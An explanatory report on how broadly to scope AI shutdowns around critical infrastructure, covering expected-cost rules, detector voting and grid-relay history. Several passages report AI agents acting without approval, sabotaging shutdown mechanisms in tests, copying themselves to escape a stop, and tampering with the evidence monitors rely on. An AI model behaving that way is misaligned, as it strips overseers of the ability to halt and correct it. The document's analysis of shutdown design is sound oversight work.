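# How much to stop: overly broad and overly narrow AI shutdowns and critical infrastructure

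## What an AI shutdown acts on and how its scope can be wrong

An AI shutdown is a deliberate act that stops an artificial intelligence system, or cuts people and machines off from it, because someone judges it too dangerous to leave running. The press and lawmakers usually call this a "kill switch", a term from factory floors, where a button halts a machine in an emergency. AI has no single off switch because its infrastructure is spread over many data centres (The Indian Express, 2026). The idea drew wide attention in 2026 after several AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools, with limited human direction) got into other organisations' computers during tests. In September the governor of California asked a panel of experts to study emergency shutoffs, and members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have proposed shutdown powers.

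The scope of a shutdown is what it acts on, which can be a session, an account, a capability, a model, a developer's whole service or a data centre. An overly broad shutdown also stops safe, legitimate activity. An overly narrow one leaves the dangerous activity running, or able to resume, outside its scope.

### From a clerk's screen to the model weights

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to help pay its suppliers. A clerk asks the accounting software to check an invoice and pay it if everything is in order. The software sends the request and the invoice text to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) running elsewhere. The model's reply is only data. If it calls for a payment, the accounting software sends the instruction to the payment system, then sends the result to the model and requests the next step. Six security agencies from five countries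 describe agents in much this way in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as a model combined with tools, outside data, memory and a planning routine.

The closest place to stop the AI is therefore the company's own software. Its IT staff can switch off the AI feature, end the agent's process or withdraw its permission to use the payment tool, and people outside the company may not notice. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep the ability to "pull the plug" on an agent at any time. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the agency's warning that this may require restricting the agent's network access and breaking its connection to the model, as well as ending its process. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports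 that the NCSC also advised keeping the agent, its supporting infrastructure and inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) separate where possible. That separation also gives an operator more than one place to stop the system.

Each request carries a credential, often a secret key, that tells the model's developer which account sent it. The developer can suspend the account, and the account holder can revoke the key. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving every agent workload its own identity, so that staff can withdraw access from one without affecting the rest. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security firm, likes credentials that expire, so that no agent runs indefinitely by default.

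But one account can serve many users. If the maker of the accounting software holds the account, suspending it cuts off every firm that bought the product. The developer also has to be able to tell which users have the trait that creates the danger. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not separate them from American users, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, and switched the models off for everybody.

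The next target is the application programming interface (API), through which outside software reaches the model. Here the developer can slow requests down, refuse them, disable one capability such as web browsing, or withdraw one model and leave the others up. The change affects everyone who uses that API. But a popular model is often available elsewhere too, because cloud companies resell access to other developers' models on their own platforms. Closing the developer's API does not necessarily cut off access through those platforms.

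The interface usually depends on a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers, storage and network connections. The provider can cut off a developer entirely or disconnect a particular group of machines. Stopping one dangerous job is harder, because the provider knows more about how much hardware a customer uses than about what the customer does with it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, has sections on verifying customers' identities, classifying workloads and accounting for computing power. A provider would need roughly that information to stop one job without stopping others.

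The request ends at the inference servers, machines with specialised chips that hold a working copy of the model in memory. Their operator can halt the program, disconnect the machines or turn off the power. Sources disagree about how much this achieves. Mondaq's article predicts that closing a data centre would be effective, because nearly all AI currently runs in data centres. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, A-Team Insight's analysis for the financial technology trade, accepts this only for a workload that runs in one place. If a service has copies in several regions, traffic can move away from the closed site and the software can restart elsewhere. A-Team Insight's argument is stronger, because operators of large services keep copies in several data centres so that losing one does not interrupt the service.

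Servers run an AI model by loading its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Turning off a server does not delete the weights. A developer can lock away or delete its own copies, but anyone else who has a copy and enough hardware can keep running the model. No one can recall every copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro, for *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that AI already runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and that an authority would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

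Along this path, the people who can stop things tend not to be the people who know what those things are for. The water company knows why it sent the request but can stop only its own requests. The data-centre operator can stop everything in the building but may have little idea what most of it does. An order to the operator can therefore be both too broad and too narrow. Suppose a dangerous agent runs in one building and has a standby copy in another country. If a minister closes the building, the agent's traffic moves to the standby copy within minutes, while a payroll firm whose only site is on the next floor loses service.

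### Five decisions in one phrase

Anyone who orders a shutdown decides what to stop, how severely, on what trigger, by whose authority and for how long. The phrase "kill switch" doesn't distinguish between these decisions, and people who argue about a kill switch often have different ones in mind.

The most visible choice in an AI shutdown is what to shut down. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, as published by the campaign group ControlAI, is a clause that the Labour MP proposed for a UK cyber security bill. It would let ministers order the closure of data centres or the AI systems running in them in an emergency. Closing a data centre affects every tenant in the building, while closing an AI system may affect only one program.

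The severity of a shutdown is separate from its target, because the same target can be slowed, restricted, suspended or powered off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, lists such measures separately, as steps in a graduated response. At the water company, slowing the model would create a backlog of invoices, while restricting it by removing its payment tool would still let it check them. The clerks would have to do everything by hand only if the model were suspended or powered off.

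A trigger is the condition that must be met before a shutdown may, or must, happen. A false trip is a shutdown when no danger called for one, and a missed trip is the absence of a shutdown when the danger was real. These errors are separate from errors of scope, since even a false trip can stop only the systems it was meant to stop. Triggers differ mainly in which of the two errors they allow. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that staff should pause the activity in question unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI therefore accepts some false trips in order to miss fewer real dangers. That may suit an internal research run, but it suits a hospital's supplier less well. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's article that a switch with an overly sensitive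 trigger or unclear standards could itself do economic harm.

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to shut down AI that is built into office software. Each has information the other lacks. For example, the vendor may notice the same odd behaviour at forty customers, while the customer knows that wages are due to go out that night. A government may be able to overrule both, but it would depend on them for information.

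The duration of a shutdown gets the least attention, but it partly determines who is harmed, because many organisations can do without a system for an hour but not for a week. Duration also raises the question of who may approve a restart. Gulf News recommends settling that before an incident, along with who may order the stop.

### Critical infrastructure, and three ways to hit it

Most of the worry about overly broad shutdowns concerns critical infrastructure, such as power, water, health care, finance and transport. Congress adopted the US definition in 2001, and the Congressional Research Service still relied on it in *Critical Infrastructure* in March 2026. The U.S. Code section *Critical infrastructures protection* defines the term as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would severely weaken the country's security, its economic security,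 or the health or safety of its people. The same section makes it US policy that any disruption of such systems be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable, and minimally detrimental". This policy is a fair first specification for an AI shutdown, although Congress did not write it with one in mind.

The UK definition appears in the frequently asked questions on the *Contact Us* page of the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). It covers assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, and the essential workers who run them. An element is critical if its loss or compromise could do major harm to the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, or could significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Both definitions are based on the consequences of losing something and neither mentions AI, so whether a model matters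 to critical infrastructure depends on what would fail without it. The NPSA does list data centres as a separate sector, like water and energy, so in the UK closing a large one may count as a disruption of critical infrastructure regardless of who its tenants are.

A shutdown can reach the water company in three different ways. The most direct is through AI inside the control process. If a model sets pump speeds and chlorine doses, something else must take over as soon as it stops. That fallback might be an earlier model, another supplier's model, simpler software or a person at a control panel. Otherwise, the plant has to go into a safe state, in which a stopped system causes no further harm. A pump can perhaps stop for an hour while the reservoir drains, but a hospital ventilator cannot. In guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, six agencies write that AI agents increasingly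 operate across critical infrastructure, yet advise organisations to give them only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude chlorine dosing.

A utility depends less directly on AI that does supporting work, such as scheduling repair crews, ordering spare parts or sorting security alerts. Water keeps flowing when this AI stops, and the damage builds up as repairs are delayed and queues grow. Security monitoring is an exception, because an intruder can exploit the gap immediately. The Indian Express says an abrupt AI shutdown might expose systems to cyber attacks. It cites no source for this, but the mechanism is simple. A utility that relies on a model to sort its alerts loses that monitoring as soon as the model stops, possibly during the attack that prompted the shutdown.

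The water company could also lose its billing system even if it uses no AI, because the servers are in the same data centre as somebody else's dangerous model. In finance, A-Team Insight lists trading systems, settlement, risk engines, market data and compliance archives as systems that could go down this way. An executive of the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that halting everything to stop one misbehaving agent would do more damage than the agent.

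Britain's exposure is large. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, 62% of large businesses rely on data-centre services, and ten operators take 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity. The paper also describes how, in July 2022, two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave and took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. Although heat rather than a shutdown order caused the outage, the case shows how much a hospital loses when its data centre fails. It doesn't show how often hospitals share a data centre with a frontier model, because the paper describes these sites as serving one trust. That frequency matters more here, because shutting down a building that one AI developer leases whole affects no other tenants, though the developer's own customers still lose their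 service.

Operators could avoid much of this damage by isolating only the dangerous workload. A-Team Insight describes this approach as more proportionate but harder, because someone must already have mapped which systems run where and what depends on them, and must have rehearsed the isolation. Without that map, the authorities must either leave the dangerous workload running or shut down other systems along with it.

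### What a stop does not undo

Even a shutdown with exactly the right scope can only prevent the agent's later actions. In the example of the clerk's invoice, someone might stop the agent a second after it has sent a payment instruction. Gulf News uses a similar hypothetical to point out that stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction. By then the instruction is in a different system, which received it from an authorised source and will process it under its own rules, without checking whether the agent is still running.

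What the company can do depends on how far the payment has got. While the instruction waits in a queue, staff can freeze the queue or delete the entry, if they know it is there and have the authority. Once the instruction has gone to the bank, they have to ask the bank to stop it. After the money has reached the supplier's account, the company will usually need the supplier's agreement or a legal claim to get it back. None of these steps involves the AI model, so powering off every server that runs it would not help with any of them. Payments are the clearest example, but A-Team Insight points out that an agent may also have launched jobs, changed records or passed instructions to other services before anyone cut its computing power, and that this work can carry on.

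A sudden stop can also leave a job half done. If the agent has sent the payment but has not yet marked the invoice as paid, a clerk or a restarted agent may pay it again. Staff need to check unfinished transactions before they turn anything back on, which may be hard to do from the records. In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an intruder takes over a procurement agent's excessive privileges and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because everything happens under a trusted agent's identity. Working out which of last month's payments were fraudulent could take much longer than stopping the agent, which would take only a moment.

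In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that, without approval, had altered an Australian gym booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Little was at stake, but shutting down the assistant would not have put the customer back on the list, just as a shutdown would not have recovered the water company's money. For actions that are costly or hard to reverse, the six agencies recommend human approval before the agent acts, and they say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it.

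## Theory: choosing how much to stop

Whoever orders a shutdown usually has to choose its scope before knowing whether the alarm is true. Stopping for a false alarm causes needless disruption, while too small a stop for a real one lets most of the harm go ahead. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, argues that lawmakers must consider both risks together. The obvious way is to estimate each in dollars and compare them.

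### An expected-cost rule

Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, and H the cost of the harm if nobody intervenes. A stop of scope s averts a share r(s) of that harm. It also causes disruption costing D(s), which people suffer even if the alarm is false. On average, then, the stop averts p × H × r(s) of harm at a cost of D(s). Widening from a narrower scope s1 to a wider scope s2 is worthwhile only if

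p × H × [r(s2) − r(s1)] > D(s2) − D(s1)

In words, the extra harm averted, multiplied by the chance that the danger is real, has to exceed the extra disruption.

Suppose an AI agent on one customer's account appears to be breaking into banks and would cause $10bn of harm if nobody stopped it. The developer can suspend the account or withdraw the model from everyone. A government can close the data-centre region (a group of neighbouring data centres) where the model runs. The figures below are invented. The last three columns give the average harm averted minus the disruption.

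| Scope | Share of harm averted | Disruption | Net benefit if p = 2% | Net benefit if p = 10% | Net benefit if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 0.3 | $1m | $59m | $299m | $1.5bn |
| Model | 0.8 | $200m | −$40m | $600m | $3.8bn |
| Region | 0.95 | $3bn | −$2.8bn | −$2.05bn | $1.75bn |

Suspending the account is worth its cost once p, the chance that the danger is real, exceeds about 1 in 3,000. Withdrawing the model averts another half of the harm, or $5bn, for another $199m of disruption, so it is better than suspending only the account when p is above about 0.04. Closing the region averts at most a further $1.5bn and costs a further $2.8bn, so it would not be justified even if the danger were certain to be real. With that certainty, the total harm would have to exceed about $18.7bn for closing the region to be better than withdrawing the model, and twice that if the alarm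 had only an even chance of being true.

The rule compares each stop with a narrower one because a stop can be better than doing nothing and still be too broad. At p = 50%, closing the region is $1.75bn better than doing nothing, so an official who has power over buildings but not over models would have good reason to close it. Withdrawing the model would be about $2bn better than closing the region. A law that gives a minister only the broadest power can therefore lead to an overly broad shutdown even when the minister reasons correctly.

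Suppose the agent has copies of itself on other accounts, which carry on when the developer suspends the first one. The account stop then averts nothing, so r falls from 0.3 to 0. Withdrawing the model now only has to be better than doing nothing, which it is when p is above 0.025, rather than 0.04 as before. The wider stop is therefore easier to justify when the narrow one fails. But someone who considers the scopes one at a time might find that the account stop isn't worth its $1m cost, give up there, and never consider the model stop, which would have had a net benefit of $600m at p = 0.1. It is safer to work out the net benefit of every available scope and choose the scope with the highest.

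Disruption can also be reduced. If the region's customers had good fallbacks and closing it cost $500m rather than $3bn, closing the region would be better than stopping the model whenever p was above 0.2. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that, in the most extreme emergencies, officials are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown when they know that food, medicine and power supplies can survive it. On this view, investing in backups reduces the damage from a shutdown and also makes a necessary shutdown more likely.

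### What an off switch takes for granted

The shares in the example are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate in an emergency. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis of how AI could lead to extinction or collapse, argue that relying on a simple off switch assumes people can notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They accept that these assumptions can hold for a system with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often the assumptions fail, but it is a good guide to what could make r(s) smaller or D(s) larger than planners expect.

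Danger is hardest to notice in time when no single act looks dangerous. Perez describes an assistant that drifts away from its task one sensible step at a time, so the problem shows only in the whole sequence. He cites Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift*, in which a monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But an agent can take three or four steps in seconds, which gives an automatic limit enough time to act but is probably too short for a committee to respond.

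A dangerous AI system may be easy or almost impossible to trace, depending on how far it has spread. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe two cases in the emergency shutdown appendix of *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. In their optimistic case, a rogue system is in a few data centres that the authorities can quickly find, perhaps from its internet addresses, and switch off. In their pessimistic case, many copies are running on home computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and they think finding all the copies might be effectively impossible.

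Some of their remedies work before anyone orders a stop. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work platforms could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for a rogue system to rent computers, move money or hire help. In the rule, such checks raise r for narrow stops, because the copies have fewer places to go. They also avoid most of the disruption of a shutdown, although honest customers would have to put up with them every day.

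If a system has already spread beyond data centres, the options for stopping it are much worse. Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, or deploying cyber weapons. They say it is unclear whether any of these would work. These would be the most disruptive stops anyone has proposed (a large D), and the share of harm they would avert (r) is unknown, which makes this the worst case for applying the rule.

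A physically larger stop doesn't necessarily avert more harm, either. Withdrawing one credential at the right place could avert more than cutting the power to a whole building. Perez lists six places to halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds that a stop at any one of them is only partial. If an operator blocks one tool, the agent may retry, switch to another or find a different route. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

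An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites artificial tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models, trying to finish a task, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. He also cites a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios in which the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the problems measured. Both rates are too high to rely on the model's cooperation. Perez proposes putting the stop in the conventional software that carries out the model's output, where the model cannot overrule it.

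The last assumption, that stopping is safer than carrying on, is false for some machines. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in balance. A sudden halt can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators feared, so they have to shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish cutting the power at once from a controlled stop, which cuts it only after the machine has stopped. Two shutdowns with the same scope can do very different amounts of harm, so D should depend on the manner of the stop as well as its size. If an AI model is adjusting the plant's valves, withdrawing it in the middle of a reaction could do more harm than withdrawing it after the operators have taken over.

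Sienicki and Sienicki add that, less visibly, people can lose the ability to manage without a system they have used for years. An organisation then still has the legal right to switch the system off, but no workable way to do so. A hospital that keeps a second copy of its AI model as a fallback will barely notice when the first one stops, but if the model itself is the danger, the second copy keeps that danger running. A fallback reduces disruption without reducing r only if it is different enough from what it replaces.

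### Starting narrow or starting wide

The rule so far treats the choice of scope as final. But investigators learn more during an incident, so they also have to decide how much to stop in the meantime. They could start narrow by suspending the account, and widen the stop if the activity continues. Or they could start wide by withdrawing the model, and restore it as soon as they can show that the alarm was false or that a narrower stop is enough.

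The same comparison works for each hour of waiting. Suppose p is 10% and the harm, if real, grows by $100m an hour. Withdrawing the model averts 80% of it, while suspending the account averts 30%. Withdrawal therefore averts $50m an hour more if the harm is real, or $5m an hour on average. Suppose also that customers have backups that last four hours, so withdrawal costs them $2m an hour for the first four hours and $25m an hour after that.

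The wide stop is cheaper for the first four hours. From the fifth hour, it costs five times as much as the harm it averts. The developer should then restore the model and keep only the account suspended, unless investigators have found evidence that raises p to at least 50%. If the harm grows by only $10m an hour, the wide stop averts $0.5m an hour on average, and it is better to start with the narrow stop.

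Starting with a wide stop therefore makes sense only if it can be lifted quickly. On these figures, if officials need two days to approve a restart, the wide stop costs about $1.1bn and averts $240m in losses on average. An organisation that has never practised restoring a service should be slow to adopt a policy of stopping before investigating, because it doesn't know how long the stop will last.

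Fixed hourly figures leave out the best reason for starting wide, which is that waiting can make a later wide stop less effective. If the agent uses the first hour to copy itself to other companies' servers, withdrawing the model in the second hour might avert 30% of the harm instead of 80%, so the option to widen the stop would be worth much less. If a dangerous system can copy itself, that is therefore a reason to favour a wide stop even when the harm in the first hour is small.

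Gruetzemacher chooses between the two approaches according to what has gone wrong. His framework covers only catastrophic losses of control, where regaining control would be extremely costly. Some of these are accidents, as when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic, easily reset stops like the trading halts on stock exchanges. They work because the danger comes from the interaction, so breaking the connection ends it. In other cases, an AI system is actively working against human control. For these he recommends escalation, a series of increasingly severe steps approved by progressively higher authorities. Officials keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is over.

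The reasoning about accidents is convincing, but the advice on adversaries is harder to accept as a general rule, because an adversary can use the time between steps. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped its operators but still depends on computers they can identify. A cautious first step during that period could waste the only chance of a complete stop. He borrows the ladder of steps from nuclear strategy, and says its purpose here is less to send signals than to keep the response proportionate and properly authorised. Those are good reasons to have a ladder, but they don't require the authorities to start at the lowest step. A better plan would let them start higher when the system can copy itself.

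He also expects a gap in the middle of the ladder. If an incident has outgrown one data centre, it has probably spread much further, so closing two or three more is unlikely to be enough, and a government might have to go straight to cutting off whole cloud regions or parts of the network. At the top of the ladder is the emergency shutdown of power and production, which could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. He generally opposes automatic triggers at this level because of the harm a false positive would do, with a possible exception for incidents that have already disabled the people who would give the order. He wants very high confidence before anyone acts, but concedes in a footnote that it may not come quickly, and his framework doesn't solve that problem.

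Lifting a stop needs as much care as imposing one. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials lift a stop while the dangerous system can still run, they will be back where they started. He suggests first restoring systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. In the banking example, the developer could restore the model without access to outside tools, so that most customers get their service back while investigators keep looking for other copies of the agent.

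### The trigger is a separate problem

Choosing the right scope doesn't help if the stop happens at the wrong time or doesn't happen. For example, in February 2026, according to Perez, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it worried that pranksters might press them and make people fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

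Engineers who protect power grids have precise terms for these qualities. They use relays, which detect faults and open circuit breakers to disconnect the affected equipment. Dependability is the likelihood that a relay operates when there is a fault it should clear. Security, which here does not mean cybersecurity, is the likelihood that it does not operate when there is no such fault. Selectivity is the ability to disconnect only the faulty section and keep power on everywhere else. In AI shutdowns, poor dependability leads to missed trips, poor security to false trips, and poor selectivity to shutdowns of the wrong scope.

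On a power grid, the relay nearest the fault normally acts first. Another relay covering a larger area waits briefly and acts only if the fault is still there. This narrow-first policy takes a fraction of a second to carry out. An AI operator can follow the same policy, but not as quickly, because it may take hours to find out whether suspending an account has worked.

Making a single detector more sensitive improves dependability but reduces security. Using several detectors and choosing how many must agree gives designers more options. Suppose each detector misses 5% of real dangers, raises a false alarm in 2% of checks where there is no danger, and errs independently of the others. A one-of-two system stops the AI if either detector raises an alarm, a two-of-two system only if both do, and a two-of-three system if at least two of the three do. The last column in the table assumes that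 one check in 1,000 involves real danger.

| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips | Chance that a trip is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| One of two | 0.25% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Two of two | 9.75% | 0.04% | 69% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.1% | 46% |

A two-of-three arrangement has lower rates of both missed dangers and false trips than a single detector. It misses a danger only if at least two detectors miss it, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The same calculation with 0.02 gives a false-trip rate of about 0.1%. Each of the other two arrangements reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

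The last column gives p, which links the trigger to the choice of scope. Real danger is rare in this example, so most alarms from a one-of-two system are false and p is only 2.5%. With the figures from the banking case, that is enough to justify suspending the account but too little to justify withdrawing the model. An alarm from a two-of-three system gives a p of 46%, which is easily enough to justify withdrawing the model. A single trigger for every scope will set off wide stops too easily or narrow ones too slowly, so it would be sensible to let any one detector suspend an account automatically and to require agreement between detectors before anything wider.

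Requiring a person to confirm the alarm increases missed trips, as two-of-two voting does. If the person approves 90% of true alarms, the two-of-three system's miss rate rises from 0.7% to about 11%. Even 90% may be optimistic when a wrong decision is costly and embarrassing. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. Human confirmation makes sense when a false trip would be very costly, as long as designers account for the missed trips it adds.

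This arithmetic assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, which is unlikely for AI detectors. Three monitors built on similar models will share much of their training data, and may all miss the same kind of harmful behaviour. They may also read the same logs, so that a gap in the logs could cause all three to miss the same danger. Suppose a shared blind spot covers 3% of real dangers, while each detector still misses 5% overall. The two-of-three system then misses about 3.1%, more than four times the figure in the table. Adding a fourth and fifth similar detector would hardly help, since the system would still miss everything in the blind spot.

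Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that safeguards in general can look separate but fail together if they depend on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. Power engineers have found limits to voting as well. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) cites an analysis by Sandoval and colleagues in which two-of-three voting made misoperation of a transformer's protection three times less likely. But the paper adds that voting cannot prevent every misoperation caused by hidden failures, which are defects in the protection equipment that nobody notices until it has to act.

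The natural remedy is to use different kinds of detector. *Voting Framework for Distributed Real-Time Ethernet based Dependable and Safe Systems* (2020), a paper on industrial sensors, notes that voting schemes tacitly assume identical sensors and that a mixture could greatly increase confidence in some uses. It also allows for votes of unequal weight. For an AI agent, one detector might be a model that reads the agent's messages, another a simple count of its network connections, and the third a bank's own fraud check, which runs on records the agent may not be able to alter. This matters because, as Perez stresses, a capable system may tamper with the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. Unlike a component that fails by accident, an agent that hides its activity may defeat every detector that relies on the agent's own reports.

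The settings don't have to be fixed. On some grids, digital relays adjust their settings as conditions change to keep a reasonable balance between security and dependability. A developer could likewise make the trigger more sensitive while testing a new model internally, when a false trip does little harm, and less sensitive for a mature model that hospitals are using. The operators of the hospital service would then be accepting a somewhat higher risk of missed trips, and they should make that decision openly and beforehand.

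### Where the numbers run out

Nobody knows p or H well. In the banking example, withdrawing the model is better than suspending the account if p is above 40% when H is $1bn, or above 0.4% when H is $100bn. Someone who can't narrow H further, and who thinks the chance of danger is between 1% and 10%, can't use the rule to choose between them. But suspending the account is worth it even at the lowest value of H if p is above about 1 in 300. The rule is therefore less reliable for expensive stops, where officials most need help, than for cheap, narrow ones.

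Past incidents give little help in estimating p. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. This suggests that missed trips are common once harm occurs. But a database of harms is unlikely to include false trips, so it cannot show which error is more frequent. A record with few warnings may also be misleading. Perez draws on an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that more capable systems might avoid the kinds of misbehaviour people would detect, so that warnings become rarer while the danger grows.

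People often disagree about scope because they disagree about H. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, believe that AI development on its present course is unacceptably likely to cause human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand, and they list emergency response among the questions that still need research. Someone who shares their view will put a very large H into the rule. When H is $10bn, closing the region is never better than withdrawing the model, but when H is $10 trillion, it is better if p is above about 0.2%.

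The calculation stops being useful when the possible harm is extinction. If H is infinite, any chance of it justifies responding to every alarm with the widest stop that would avert even slightly more of the harm. People who fear shutdowns more than AI can use the same reasoning against stopping, because a long blackout also has some small chance of leading to disaster. It is better to ask how much each wider stop would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and how likely it is to cause one. Those questions are about r(s) and D(s), which engineers can at least test.

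Total losses in dollars also don't show who bears them. In the example, the $10bn of harm falls on banks and their customers, while the $200m of disruption falls on businesses that use the same model and have done nothing wrong. The developer decides whether to withdraw the model but may bear little of either loss. Suppose it would bear 10% of the disruption, through refunds and lost sales, but only 1% of the harm. If it considered only its own losses, it would withdraw the model only above a p of about 40%, ten times the level that is best for everyone. Perez notes that the party profiting from a system may have little incentive to interrupt it. A government might instead withdraw the model too readily if voters would blame it for an attack but blame the developer for the outage. Compensating the firms that lose service would make a wide stop fairer, though someone would still have to decide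 who pays.

Deaths are even harder to fit into the rule. Governments put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether a road barrier is worth building. Those values describe tiny risks spread over many people, and few people would use them to decide whether to cut off an identifiable patient's ventilator. Suppose closing a region would certainly cause two deaths in hospitals and has a 10% chance of preventing thirty. The closure would reduce expected deaths by one. Many people would still refuse to order it, because the order would cause the two deaths, while the thirty might never have happened anyway.

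Officials could keep deaths out of the dollar total and list them separately, so that whoever decides can see both. They could also rule out any stop that would cut off life support, unless someone has confirmed that a fallback is working, and apply the expected-cost rule only to the stops that remain. Ruling out those stops would protect the patients planners know about, but one hospital without a fallback could then prevent the closure of a whole region during an attack that threatens other hospitals.

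## Older emergency stops: power grids, markets and mobile networks

Nobody has enough experience of AI shutdowns to know how often they would go wrong or how much disruption they would cause. But power companies, stock exchanges and mobile networks have used emergency stops for decades, and official investigators have examined several that failed. The main kinds of emergency stop differ in what they stop and who makes the decision.

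| Emergency stop | Unit it stops | Trigger | Who decides | How service returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | One power line, transformer or generator | Electrical readings outside a set range | Engineers, when they choose the settings | The equipment reconnects automatically, or an operator reconnects it |
| Load shedding | Blocks of electricity customers | Frequency or voltage below a set level | Grid planners, in advance | Operators reconnect customers when there is enough power |
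| Controls on a broker's orders | One firm's orders, or one of its systems | An order or running total above a set limit | The broker, under federal rules | The broker fixes the fault and restarts |
| US market-wide halt | All trading in US-listed shares | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 share index since the previous close | Exchanges and regulators, in advance | Trading reopens after 15 minutes, or the next day after a 20% fall |
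| Emergency mobile shutdown | Mobile service in a tunnel, a station or a city | An official's judgement that there is a threat | State or federal security officials | Officials ask the networks to switch service back on |

Only the mobile shutdown depends on someone's judgement at the time. The power grid and market stops are automatic, with triggers that people choose in advance.

### Relays and the 2003 blackout

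When a power line touches a tree, the short circuit makes the current jump and the voltage fall. A relay at each end of the line measures both, divides the voltage by the current, and opens the circuit breakers if the result stays too low for too long. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that each relay has three settings, called zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and acts after a brief delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and acts after one or two seconds, as a backup for equipment closer to the fault.

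On 14 August 2003 this backup disconnected lines that had no fault. Earlier that afternoon several lines in northern Ohio had short-circuited against untrimmed trees, and their power had moved onto the remaining lines. The alarm system at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had also failed. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay, working as designed, disconnected one of the remaining lines, Sammis-Star. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage, which produced much the same reading as a distant short circuit.

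Relays with zone 3 settings, or zone 2 settings that reached as far, disconnected another thirteen important lines in the next five minutes. Each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, in a blackout that hit an area with about 50 million people. Some Americans waited four days for power, and estimates of the US cost range from $4bn to $10bn.

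The task force concluded that these relays greatly widened the blackout and sped it up, though they did not cause it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something and short-circuiting. One Ohio line did last 20 minutes at 160–180% of its normal rated load. The investigators thought even 15 extra minutes might have let operators recognise the problem and deliberately cut off some customers, though they admitted that no model could predict how long the delay would have been.

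Relay trips also contained the blackout. Long lines between Pennsylvania and New York disconnected early, and when the last links opened, the north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed mostly unaffected. No operator ordered the split. The investigators simulated schemes built to detect a spreading failure and divide the grid at chosen places, and concluded that these would have been ineffective that day.

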